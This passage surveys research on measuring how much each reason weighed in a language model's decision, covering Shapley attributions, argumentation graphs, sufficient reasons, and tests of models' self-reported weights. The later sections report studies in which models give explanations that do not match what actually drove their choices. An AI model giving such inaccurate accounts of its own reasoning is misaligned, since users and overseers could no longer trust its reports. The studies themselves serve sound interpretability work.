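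No measure could satisfy all the principles, because some of them conflict. In another example from Kampik and colleagues, one argument supports three others, a supporter of the topic and two attackers, which have no strength without it. When the argument's own strength is 0.8, the topic's final strength is 0.42. Deleting the argument would raise the topic's strength to 0.5, which implies that its contribution is negative, but making the argument slightly stronger would also raise the topic's strength, which implies that its contribution is positive. Both answers are correct, because the first describes the effect of the argument's presence and the second describes the effect of a small change in its strength. A researcher who asks how much a reason weighed has to decide which effect she means.

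### Groups of arguments

*Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) extends these measures to sets of arguments. Deleting both full-strength attackers restores the topic to 0.5, so the pair contributes −0.5, although each attacker alone contributes 0. When sets are allowed, the removal measure satisfies the first principle under all five rules.

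A set of arguments can also make a contribution opposite in sign to that of each member. Naudot and colleagues show a graph in which two arguments each count against the topic but together count in its favour. Suppose, for example, that either of two drugs taken alone would add 4 to the case for a treatment plan, but side effects reduce the benefit of taking both to 2. Deleting either drug from the plan with both raises the score from 2 to 4, so each contributes −2. Deleting both lowers the score from 2 to 0, so together they contribute 2.

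Naudot and colleagues propose a consistency principle that forbids such reversals. Removal and the Shapley value both violate it under every rule. The fault seems to be in the principle, not the measures, since the drugs do behave this way. A function that takes the largest gradient in the set satisfies the principle, but only because it leaves out how the members interact.

Shapley values for groups of arguments add up to the topic's change if a researcher fixes the groups in advance and treats each as one player. They may not add up if she calculates each group's value with every argument outside it as a separate player.

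In an argument graph, a researcher can delete an attack and keep both arguments, but in a prompt she can't keep two sentences and delete only the relation between them. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) studies graphs that contain only attacks, and one of its measures uses such deletions. The paper also uses a Shapley measure that divides an argument's loss of strength among the attacks on it. Applied to the coerced promise, this measure would assign the promise's whole loss to the threat's attack, without treating the threat as a reason to stay at home.

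### Who draws the graph?

The arrows in an argument graph give each fact its role, as the example of the benefit and the sentience shows. The topic, "We should help this creature", has an initial strength of 0.5. The benefit supports the topic and has an initial strength of 0, and the sentience supports the benefit and has a strength of 1. With both facts, the benefit and the topic rise to 1. With either fact alone, the topic stays at 0.5. This is the pattern of an enabler, and the arrows mark the benefit as the reason.

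Swapping the two facts, so that the benefit supports the sentience and the sentience supports the topic, leaves the topic's final strength unchanged for every combination of facts. In both graphs, removal gives each fact 0.5 and the Shapley value gives each 0.25. The graphs have different arrows, but no score they produce can show which one fits a model.

If a language model draws the argument graph and a fixed rule calculates the verdict from it, the arrows describe how that system reached its verdict. They don't explain why the language model chose those arrows and strengths. If the language model makes a recommendation first and draws the graph afterwards, the graph is only a claim about how the model reached that recommendation, and it may be false.

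Some of these claims are testable. Suppose a model recommends that Ruth go, then draws an argument graph in which the threat attacks her promise. If a prompt says that her friend threatened her and she refused to promise anything, the threat has nothing to attack, so it shouldn't lower the score. If it does, the graph is wrong, or at least incomplete. Prompts that only include or omit the benefit and the sentience couldn't show that the model had drawn those two facts wrongly.

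## What can be inferred about a model's behaviour from its attribution scores?

If a loan model's attribution scores come from SHAP or integrated gradients, a large positive credit for income does not in general imply that earning more would help the applicant, and a credit near 0 for length of residence does not in general imply that the model ignores it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which quotes a paper on clinical trials that made the second inference. That paper took Shapley values close to 0 to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on its measure of patient survival.

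### The same credit with opposite behaviour

The proof covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness means the same as it did for integrated gradients, except that the baseline output is an average if there are several baselines. If a model's output is a sum of functions that each take a single input, a linear method gives each input the credit it would get if its function were the whole model.

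A model with one input is enough to show the problem. Suppose the input is the number of hours of work that the friend's move needs, the actual number is 3, and the baseline is 0. Three models give the following scores for going, and each score changes at a steady rate between one column and the next:

| | 0 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours | Credit for the 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
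| Model B | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Model C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

When a model has only one input, a complete method must credit that input with the model's score at 3 hours minus its score at 0 hours. The hours therefore get the same credit in models A and B, although an extra hour of work raises A's score and lowers B's. Models A and C respond identically to any change of up to an hour, but the hours get a credit of 3 in A and 0 in C. If the method is also linear, the same is true of models with more inputs, because adding a separate function of, say, how far away Ruth lives wouldn't change the credit for the hours.

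Bilodeau and colleagues show that models can behave identically near the actual input, in any given way, and still have any attribution score for a feature. The score depends on the baseline, which lies at least partly outside the range of changes that interest the user. One can therefore keep a model's outputs the same within that range and change them elsewhere to produce any desired score.

Suppose someone has to tell from the credits alone whether a model's score rises or falls as the hours increase. Tossing a coin is right for 50% of rising models and 50% of falling ones. Always answering "rises" is right for 100% of rising models and 0% of falling ones, so the two success rates add up to 100% with either method. The main theorem states that no rule based only on the credits can exceed this total, if each success rate is measured on the models for which the rule does worst.

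The theorem applies when the class of possible models includes ones that behave in the relevant way near the input and consist of a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Many neural networks compute functions made of straight-line pieces, so even moderately large ones meet this condition. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models. If we know that a model is linear, we can divide an input's credit by its distance from the baseline to get the rate at which the output changes with that input.

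The inputs must also vary continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for inputs with more than a few possible values. A fact that a prompt either contains or omits has only two possible values. If it is the only fact, its credit equals the effect of deleting it, but with two facts the credit can differ from that effect. The two duplicate reasons had the same credits as the two independent reasons, although deleting one made a difference only when the reasons were independent. The clinical-trial inference is also unsafe, even though a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't, because an input with a credit of 0 can still matter, as in the example of enjoying humiliating people.

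### Ordinary models and direct tests

A guarantee about the worst case might not matter much if the worst case is rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider a simple class of models, *axⁿ* − *x*, where *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the actual input is 1. If the baseline inputs average 0 and their *n*th powers average between ½ and 1, the credit has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models, meaning that it is positive when a slightly higher *x* would lower the output, or negative when a slightly higher *x* would raise it. For example, take *x*² − *x* and suppose that *x*² averages 0.6 over the baseline. The output at 1 is 0 and the average output is 0.6, so the credit is −0.6, even though a slightly higher *x* would raise the output. With this baseline, about 30% of models of the form *ax*² − *x* get a credit with the wrong sign.

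Trained networks might still be easier to interpret than these formulas, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 cases per network, they changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range. They checked whether the attribution scores predicted which direction of change would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the input, such as the gradient and LIME, sometimes did much better on tables. On images no method clearly beat guessing, but each input there was a single pixel, which may rarely affect the output by itself.

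Each credit in the table of three models still correctly measures how much higher the score is at 3 hours than at 0. The theorems don't apply to incomplete methods such as the gradient, which reliably predicts the effect of a small enough change. Knowing how developers trained a model could in principle make its credits more informative, though the experiments suggest that ordinary training doesn't help much.

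Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that answer the question. For example, to find out whether an output responds at all when one input rises by up to 0.05, we can try random increases in that range and check whether the output ever changes. This test never detects a response that isn't there, but it could miss one confined to a narrow part of the range.

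Limiting how fast the output can change solves that problem. If the output never changes faster than the input, an effect of 0.01 needs a stretch of at least 0.01 to build up, which is a fifth of the range. Each random trial then has at least a one in five chance of finding the effect. Ten trials find it at least 89% of the time, and twenty find it about 99% of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of inputs. For ten inputs that may change together, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting a similar effect more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs.

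For facts in a prompt, the direct test is simply ablation, which needs far fewer runs than Shapley values do.

### Inputs that guarantee the output

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their co-authors compare attribution scores with a standard from logic. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever values the other inputs take. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any input were removed. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, call such a set an abductive explanation and call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one. Equivalently, an input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that could be changed to alter the output.

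In the toll case, the film and the restaurant together guarantee a recommendation to cross with or without the toll, and neither guarantees it alone. The pair is therefore the only sufficient reason, and the toll is irrelevant.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give a small example in which the credits and the relevance of the inputs come apart completely. If we take the two inputs to be Ruth's promise and her friend's need, the model's output is as follows:

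| Did Ruth promise? | Does her friend need help? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | −0.5 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |

Ruth promised and her friend needs help, so the output is 1. The promise alone guarantees this output, so it is relevant and the need is not. Here, SHAP treats an unknown input as equally likely to take either value. The average output is 0.75 if we know neither input, 1 if we know only the promise, 1.25 if we know only the need, and 1 if we know both. An input's credit is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes last. The promise adds 0.25 when it comes first and subtracts 0.25 when it comes last, so its credit is 0. The need adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes last, so its credit is 0.25.

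With a baseline of no promise and no need, the credits are 0.5 for the promise and 1 for the need, so the irrelevant input still gets more. This can happen without unusual outputs too. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even when a function's inputs and output are all true or false, an irrelevant input can get a higher score than a relevant one, however many inputs there are.

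### The corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues blame the choice of *v*, not Shapley's averaging. They propose setting *v*(*S*) to 1 if the set *S* is sufficient and to 0 otherwise, then calculating Shapley values as usual. In Ruth's case, the corrected scores are 1 for the promise and 0 for the need. In the toll case, they are ½ for each attraction and 0 for the toll. An input's exact corrected score is 0 if and only if the input is irrelevant.

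These scores can be hard to compute, even for some kinds of classifier whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also try a fix that needs less computation. It replaces the model's output for each input with 1 if it matches the output being explained and 0 if it doesn't, then runs SHAP as before. They tested it on every possible input to six small decision trees, a total of 112 cases. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified version never did. But they can't guarantee this for other models, because the modified output is itself a true-or-false function, and SHAP can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones for those functions too.

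Marques-Silva and colleagues estimate the corrected scores from samples and compare their rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of each list. The average overlap was 0.84 on a dataset about irises, 0.37 on one about adults' incomes, and 0 to two decimal places on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that SHAP was misleading in almost all the tests. The low overlap shows that the choice of *v* matters in practice, but concluding that SHAP's rankings are wrong also requires assuming that they should measure relevance.

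*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers a possible defence of SHAP, that credit and relevance are different things, but doubts that the credits could have a meaning that would not mislead people. It also quotes Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that an input with no influence on the prediction gets a credit of 0, and argues that the examples refute it.

The quoted claim is ambiguous. If "no influence" means that the input never makes a difference to *v*, the claim is just the null player axiom, which the examples don't violate, because the need does make a difference when Ruth hasn't promised. If "no influence" means that changing the input would make no difference in the case at hand, the examples refute the claim. Users may well understand it this way, so the warning is justified even though the mathematics of SHAP is sound.

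### Sufficient sets and weights

Relevance is a poor substitute for weight because it leaves out every reason that was outweighed. The toll counts heavily against crossing the bridge, but when the model recommends crossing, the toll's corrected score is 0. The same happens to any consideration that can only lower the chance of the actual verdict. If a set of facts that includes the toll guarantees the recommendation, the other facts in the set guarantee it without the toll, so no minimal set of sufficient reasons includes the toll.

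Corrected scores are also never negative, so they don't show whether a reason counted for or against a choice. In the example of Ruth's promise, taking away the promise would raise the output from 1 to 1.5. The promise still gets the highest possible score because it fixes the output, so its score doesn't show that it favoured going.

Sufficient sets distinguish some pairs of reasons that have the same credits. Two duplicate reasons form two separate sets, because either one guarantees the score of 4. A benefit and the sentience that enables it form one set, because both are necessary. Two independent reasons worth 2 each are harder to identify, because their sets depend on which score we want to guarantee. A score of exactly 4 requires both reasons, as with the benefit and its enabler, but a positive score requires only one, as with the duplicates.

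The sets also don't distinguish between reasons and conditions. Suppose Ruth promised freely and the model's score is 4 for a free promise and 0 otherwise. The only sufficient reason for the score of 4 contains both the promise and the absence of coercion, and each gets a corrected score of ½.

With a language model, a researcher must also decide what "whatever values the other inputs take" covers. Almost no set of facts guarantees a recommendation if the rest of the prompt can be anything, since somebody could add that the friend has cancelled the move. A researcher can therefore check sufficiency only for a fixed list of alternatives. Within that list, sufficient sets show which facts would have been enough for the recommendation, and a researcher who also wants to show how strongly each fact counted has to report the weights as well.

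### When the same prompt gets different answers

So far we have assumed that a model gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. But a language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so its answers vary. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examine how this affects three of the Shapley axioms under four implementations. They leave out additivity because they never combine scores from different games.

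| Implementation | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Runs for 10 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value with a new answer for every comparison | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley value with one stored answer per set of facts | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Shapley value within a sliding window of 3 facts | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Deleting one fact at a time | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

The numbers of runs follow from their formulas, with stored answers assumed for the sliding window.

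Efficiency fails if the model gives a new answer each time a score is needed, because the same score appears in more than one credit. With only a promise and a need, for example, half the score for "promise alone" is added to the promise's credit and subtracted from the need's. If that score is 2.2 when calculating the promise's credit and 1.8 when calculating the need's, the two halves don't cancel, and the credits add up to 0.2 too much. Storing the first answer and reusing it solves this.

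The sliding-window method takes three neighbouring facts at a time, keeps all the others in the prompt, and averages each fact's credits over the windows that contain it. This violates symmetry, because interchangeable facts can get different credits depending on their positions in the prompt. An example with a window of two facts shows how. Suppose a prompt contains an irrelevant fact followed by two duplicate reasons, either of which brings the score to 4. The second duplicate appears only in the window with the first, where each gets 2. The first duplicate also appears in the window with the irrelevant fact, where it gets 0 because the other duplicate is already in the prompt, so its average is 1.

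The "yes" entries for symmetry and the null player apply only if the researcher observes equal outputs, as Naudot and colleagues explain. Even a fact that the model ignores completely will usually seem to change the score a little, because the model's answers with and without it differ by chance. Storing answers makes the credits add up but doesn't remove this error. Naudot and colleagues warn that it can also make the model seem less random to users than it is.

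The log-odds used in Ruth's case avoid these problems in principle, because the model's probabilities don't vary from run to run. But the researcher has to estimate them, and even if she stores and reuses each estimate, the errors can be large. If the true probability is 88%, estimating the log-odds from a hundred runs gives a typical error of about 0.3, which is small enough to detect a credit of 2 but not one of 0.2.

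Naudot and colleagues tested their implementations on GPT-4.1 mini by asking it to suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. With four to ten symptoms, the credits from stored answers agreed most consistently with those from new answers, and the credits from single deletions fluctuated most. The researchers scored each set of symptoms by how similar in meaning the model's answer was to its answer to the full prompt. This score shows how much the answer changes when a symptom is missing, but not which diagnosis the symptom favoured.

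### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models write out several steps of reasoning before they answer, so a fact in the prompt may affect the answer mainly through a sentence the model writes along the way. Existing methods usually trace each generated sentence directly back to the prompt and ignore the influence of earlier generated sentences on later ones. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes a framework, CAGE, that includes this influence.

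CAGE can start from any attribution method. For each sentence the model writes, that method scores every earlier sentence, whether from the prompt or the model. CAGE replaces negative scores with 0 and rescales the others so that they sum to 1. To find how much a prompt sentence contributed to the answer, it multiplies the scores along each path from that sentence to the answer and adds up the results.

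Suppose Ruth's model writes one sentence of reasoning, "Keeping your word matters", before recommending that she go. The promise has 0.9 of the influence on that sentence, and the need has 0.1. The sentence has 0.6 of the influence on the recommendation, while the promise has 0.1 directly and the need has 0.3 directly. CAGE gives the promise 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the need 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. A method that counted only direct influence on the recommendation would give them 0.1 and 0.3, ranking the need above the promise.

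Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, the models solved arithmetic word problems with added distractor sentences. The researchers counted how many of the original sentences got between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better than the direct methods in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40% and a maximum of 134%. These gains are relative to a low starting point. Even with CAGE, fewer than half of the original sentences got a share in that range in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

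Another test deleted prompt sentences in order of credit, highest first. If the credits are accurate, the probability of the original output should fall quickly. CAGE won all 40 of these comparisons on the word problems, by 16% on average. On two other tasks, listing facts from the prompt and answering multi-step questions, it also won all 40 comparisons reported for the larger model in each family, by 11% on average. This is better evidence than the equal-share test because it doesn't rely on the assumption that every sentence in a word problem should matter equally.

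CAGE's main limitation for measuring the weights of reasons is that it removes negative scores. If the threat leads the model to write "You don't owe him anything", and that sentence makes "go" less likely, CAGE sets the sentence's effect on the recommendation to 0. The threat then gets no score through that sentence, although it counted against going. Walker and Ewetz explain that negative scores would make the totals unstable and cause influences to cancel, and their tests without this restriction gave worse results. They also describe CAGE as a simplified way of tracing influence, not a description of the model's internal computation. Because the shares always sum to 1, they show how influence divides among the sentences of the prompt, but not how strongly the prompt as a whole favoured the answer.

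### Does the credit belong to the consideration?

A sentence in a prompt can affect a model's answer without the model responding to the fact that the sentence states. In 2024, Behnam Mohammadi applied Shapley values to the parts of prompts in a simulated choice experiment and a study of cognitive biases. He reported that words with very little information had a disproportionate effect on the models' choices, and called this "token noise" (a token is a word or part of a word). Those models are now old, so the effect may be a different size in current ones, but any attribution to a prompt could have the same problem.

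More recent work often gives credit to whole pieces of information. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer the Bank of England's survey on inflation as if it were various British residents. They chose this model because its training data ended in September 2021, before the surge in prices they wanted to ask about. Each prompt described a person and gave recent inflation rates for food, restaurants, energy and other goods (in one version, 17%, 9.8%, 88% and 5%). The Shapley values showed that GPT-3.5 was especially sensitive to food prices, as people are, but Anesti and colleagues also found that it had no consistent model of how consumer prices combine into inflation.

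These credits are easier to interpret because food inflation, unlike a comma, is a consideration. Small words can still have an effect when the units are larger, but it becomes part of the credit for the information around them, or part of the baseline if they appear in every version. Earlier research had found that the order of the possible answers can also change a language model's choice, so Anesti and colleagues shuffled the order for each simulated person. This averages out the influence of the order over many prompts, but it could still affect any single answer.

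The distractors in Walker and Ewetz's word problems are an easy test of whether an attribution method credits the right sentences, because each one reads "Unrelated sentence." A harder test would use irrelevant details that seem relevant.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) finds the words in a source text that support a particular word in a model's answer, such as a date or a name. It calculates Shapley values for a separate predictor, which predicts the word by looking up similar passages. The scores can help a reader check the answer, but they don't show that the credited words affected it, because the language model is never run without those words.

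A researcher can change the wording and the meaning separately to test whether the promise gets its credit for what it means. If "I promised him" becomes "I gave him my word", the credit should stay about the same, apart from sampling error. If it becomes "I never promised him anything", the credit should disappear, because the word "promised" remains but there is no longer a promise to consider. She can also add a sentence irrelevant to the choice, such as one about the colour of the friend's front door. If that sentence gets as much credit as his injured back, the credits are too noisy to rank Ruth's reasons, or the model is responding to something other than reasons.

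## Do the weights a language model reports match the weights measured from its choices?

Ruth could also ask the language model to rate each of her three facts from −100 to 100, and it would probably give her a plausible list. Researchers can compare such a list with weights estimated from many of the model's choices, but they can't look up the model's true weights to check it.

### Estimating weights from choices

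The standard way to estimate weights, for people as well as models, is to offer many pairs of options that differ on several attributes. The options could be flats with different amounts of light and noise. For each attribute, the researcher divides the difference between the two options by the attribute's full range, so that 1 is the largest possible difference. She then fits a logistic regression, which finds the coefficients that make the recorded choices most probable:

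log-odds of choosing A = β₁*d*₁ + β₂*d*₂ + …

Here *d*₁ is the difference on the first attribute and β₁ is its coefficient. Suppose the coefficients are 3 for light and −2 for noise. If flat A is brighter by 0.5 of the range and noisier by 0.6 of the range, light contributes 1.5 and noise contributes −1.2. The total is 0.3, so the model chooses A about 57% of the time. These contributions are also Shapley values, because the fitted rule is additive and the baseline is a pair of flats that tie on every attribute.

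*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to use log-odds for this. When a language model has to state its choice in a single token, it selects the token by exactly the rule in the conditional logit, a model of choice that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1972. Each option has a score, and the difference between two scores is the log-odds of choosing one over the other. The regression also assumes that an option's score is a sum of separate amounts for its attributes. The paper's result doesn't imply this, and the assumption is false if one attribute cancels another.

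### Teaching a model random preferences

A model can report accurate weights without using any information about itself. Most people like bright, quiet flats, so a model that chooses as most people do could report accurate weights from common knowledge. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) prevented this in *Self-Interpretability* by training models to have randomly chosen preferences.

The researchers invented 100 agents, each of which made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each option had five attributes, and the researchers gave each agent a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so an agent was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 5,000 choices made according to these weights, 50 for each agent. The training data never included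 the weights themselves.

To check what the models had learned, Plunkett and colleagues had them make 50 new choices for each agent and estimated the models' weights from those choices by regression. The measured weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The researchers then showed the models more pairs of options and asked them to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without stating a choice. Each request was in a separate conversation, so a model couldn't infer its weights from its earlier choices. The reported weights correlated with the measured ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, without the training, the correlations on the same questions were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense explains very little of the result.

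A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the measured weights. That is much better than guessing, but a user who relied on one reported weight could easily be misled. Some of the mismatch may come from error in the measured weights, since 50 choices give only rough estimates of five coefficients.

Training improved the reports, raising the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues gave the models examples of correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The researchers used the intended weights as the correct answers, rather than the weights the models had learned, so that the training couldn't succeed just by teaching the models how the two differed.

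A third experiment tested whether this improvement would transfer to preferences that had not been trained into the models. The models made choices on behalf of 100 new agents, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose, and had to rely on their own ideas of what each agent would like. After the models were trained on reports about the original agents, the correlation between reported and measured weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

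This result is promising because most of the weights people want to know about didn't come from an experimenter. But it is harder to interpret than the first two results. The new agents' weights weren't random, so a model could use common sense about Valjean's tastes both to choose a cereal and to report the weights. Some of the improvement might come from learning to express common sense on a scale from −100 to 100.

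### Newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are old models, from 2024. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the first experiment on open models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families. Plunkett worked on both studies, so the replication is not independent.

They first trained five Qwen 3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All five learned to choose according to the random weights, with correlations of about 0.9 between measured and intended weights. Only the largest showed signs of being able to report those weights. After training, reported and measured weights were negatively correlated in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers cannot fully explain why. Among 15 training runs on two sizes of Gemma 4, only runs on the larger model, with 31 billion parameters, produced both accurate choices and accurate reports.

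With better training settings, the largest Qwen 3 model learned to follow the intended weights in its choices before it learned to report its weights accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the weights measured from its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but only about 0.25 with the weights it reported. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although none of the training examples contained a report. (The 0.83 isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.54, because Atkinson and colleagues calculated a correlation for each agent and averaged them.) When the researchers let the same model reason before answering, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training.

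Where a preference is stored in a model seems to affect whether the model can report it. The Qwen 3 model with 14 billion parameters processes text in a series of 40 layers. It reported its weights badly when the researchers trained all 40 layers, and much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. When they trained only later layers, the correlation between reported and measured weights was around 0 or below. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the model that put things into words can use a preference only if it is stored early enough.

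They also used integrated gradients to compare how models choose with how they report, this time assigning credit to parts of the model instead of facts in a prompt. For each of 64 trained models, they calculated how much each part contributed to the choices and to the reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. The average was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for models with inaccurate ones. The two groups overlap, so the score can't show whether a particular model reports accurately. But the difference is some evidence that accurate reports depend on the same stored preferences as choices.

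Neither study included a leading model of 2026. If reporting improves with size, the largest current models may do better, but Atkinson and colleagues found that training also affects it.

### Accurate reports and introspection

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect. Training a model to choose like Macbeth might also have taught it to describe his preferences correctly without introspecting.

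Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider this the most carefully controlled positive result on the subject, but they make a similar point. They argue that introspection in a strong sense requires that a model's report depend on its internal states and that the model represent those states as its own. The experiment doesn't show whether a model observes its decision process or retrieves a stored fact about itself, as someone might know that they are a slow reader without observing themselves reading.

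Someone who only wants accurate weights may not care which it is, and the two would give the same answers for a fixed set of preferences. They could differ when circumstances change how a reason works. A stored fact such as "promises matter a lot to me" would be true of the model in general but misleading about a case where a threat cancelled the promise. Singh and colleagues note that the experiment tests stable traits, not the computation behind any one answer.

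### Naming the most important attribute

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software and to name the most important attribute for that choice, in an answer such as "A. Safety." Each option had four attributes graded low, medium or high. For a drug, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off.

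The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen 3 14B and Ministral 3 14B, each with and without extended reasoning. They used 400 problems to fit a regression for each model, setting and subject, and 100 new problems to test it. To reduce the influence of wording, they presented each problem in four versions, varying the order of the attributes and swapping the labels A and B, and sampled three answers to each.

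On the new problems, the regression predicted the model's choice 80.4% of the time. The model named the attribute with the largest contribution in the regression 61.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of its packaging, models named the replacement in at most 0.3% of cases, so they weren't naming attributes arbitrarily.

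The difference between 80.4% and 61.0% is hard to interpret, partly because guessing is right half the time with two options but only a quarter of the time with four attributes. The second figure is also lower because the measured attribute is defined as the one that most favours the option the regression predicts, even when the model chose the other option. If the regression predicts A and the model chooses B because of safety, the measured attribute favours A and so can't be safety, and even an honest answer counts as a mismatch. This can happen in the roughly 20% of cases where the regression predicts the wrong choice. If models always name an attribute that favours their choice, all the matches come from the other 80.4% of cases, and the match rate in those cases is about 76%.

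Agreement also varied widely between models. GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning named the measured attribute in 85% of policy choices, while GPT-5-nano without it did so in only 37% of software choices. Extended reasoning improved agreement for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen 3 on all three subjects and reduced it for Ministral 3 on all three. The Ministral 3 comparison used two separately trained versions of the model, so extended reasoning may not have caused the drop.

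Many of the mismatches occur when the two largest contributions are close. If safety contributes 1.5 to a choice and efficacy contributes 1.4, a model that names efficacy is hardly wrong. Freedman and Toni sorted the cases by the gap between the two largest contributions, this time comparing the attribute the model named with the one that most favoured the option it chose. The two attributes differed in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11.0% in the quarter with the largest. The mismatches where the gap was largest are more worrying, because one attribute clearly contributed more than the others.

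### Scoring each attribute separately

Freedman and Toni also asked the same model, in a new conversation, to score from 0 to 1 how decisive each attribute was. They counted each score for whichever option was better on that attribute and added up the scores to get a verdict. They describe this as an implicit argumentation graph, but it is much simpler than the graphs that Kampik and colleagues study. Each attribute supports one option directly, and no attribute can strengthen or attack another, so the graph cannot show disabling.

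This method did about as well as asking for one attribute. The attribute with the highest score matched the regression in 61.3% of cases, and the verdict matched the regression's predicted choice in 76.7%. The scored verdicts were more consistent than direct choices when the researchers repeated or reordered a problem, but they were no closer to the regression.

The scores sometimes reflected an attribute's general importance rather than its contribution to the case. If two drugs are equally safe, safety gives no reason to choose either one and should get 0. In three of the eight combinations of model and setting, tied attributes got positive scores in 87% to 89% of cases. Their scores averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for attributes on which the options differed. Three other combinations, all with extended reasoning, almost always gave tied attributes 0.

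### Removing the attribute

When a model's answer and the regression disagree, ablation can help decide between them. In three combinations of model and subject, Freedman and Toni found 314 cases in which the model named one attribute and the regression indicated another. They removed each of the two attributes in turn and recorded whether the model's choice changed. They then repeated the test, setting each attribute to medium for both options instead of removing it.

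| Change to the problem | Attribute from the regression | Attribute the model named |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute removed | 59.2% of choices changed | 36.0% of choices changed |
| Attribute set to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

The regression did better at identifying what the choice depended on. Some choices would have changed anyway, because the models' answers vary. Across all the experiments, two answers to repeated or reordered versions of the same problem agreed on the choice only 73% of the time. The effect of removing the named attribute may therefore be smaller than 36.0%.

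These results cover only cases in which the report and the regression disagreed, so they don't show that reports are usually worse than regression. A report can also disagree with one measure and still pass deletion tests. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT to judge whether film reviews were positive and to rate the importance of each word. Its ratings were very different from those of LIME and single-word ablation, but did about as well as both on tests that deleted words.

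Asking for one attribute is also a narrow test. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) proposes a broader test for models that cite three features in order of importance. The test compares the model's ranking with how necessary and sufficient each feature is for the output, and checks whether any uncited feature scores higher than a cited one.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a model's explanations, though imperfect, help people and other systems predict what it will do. It also finds that their quality varies by feature. Highly misleading explanations were more common for radiation therapy in predicting breast cancer recurrence (a relative risk of 1.83, where 1 means no difference) and for education in predicting income (1.60). The relative risk was about 1 for race, sex and age in the income task, so the models don't seem to have systematically hidden the influence of these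 characteristics.

### How well do people know their own weights?

Psychologists have argued about the same problem in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Subjects were sometimes unaware that something had influenced them, even when it had an important effect. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their responses by judging which causes seem plausible, much as a model might guess its weights from common sense.

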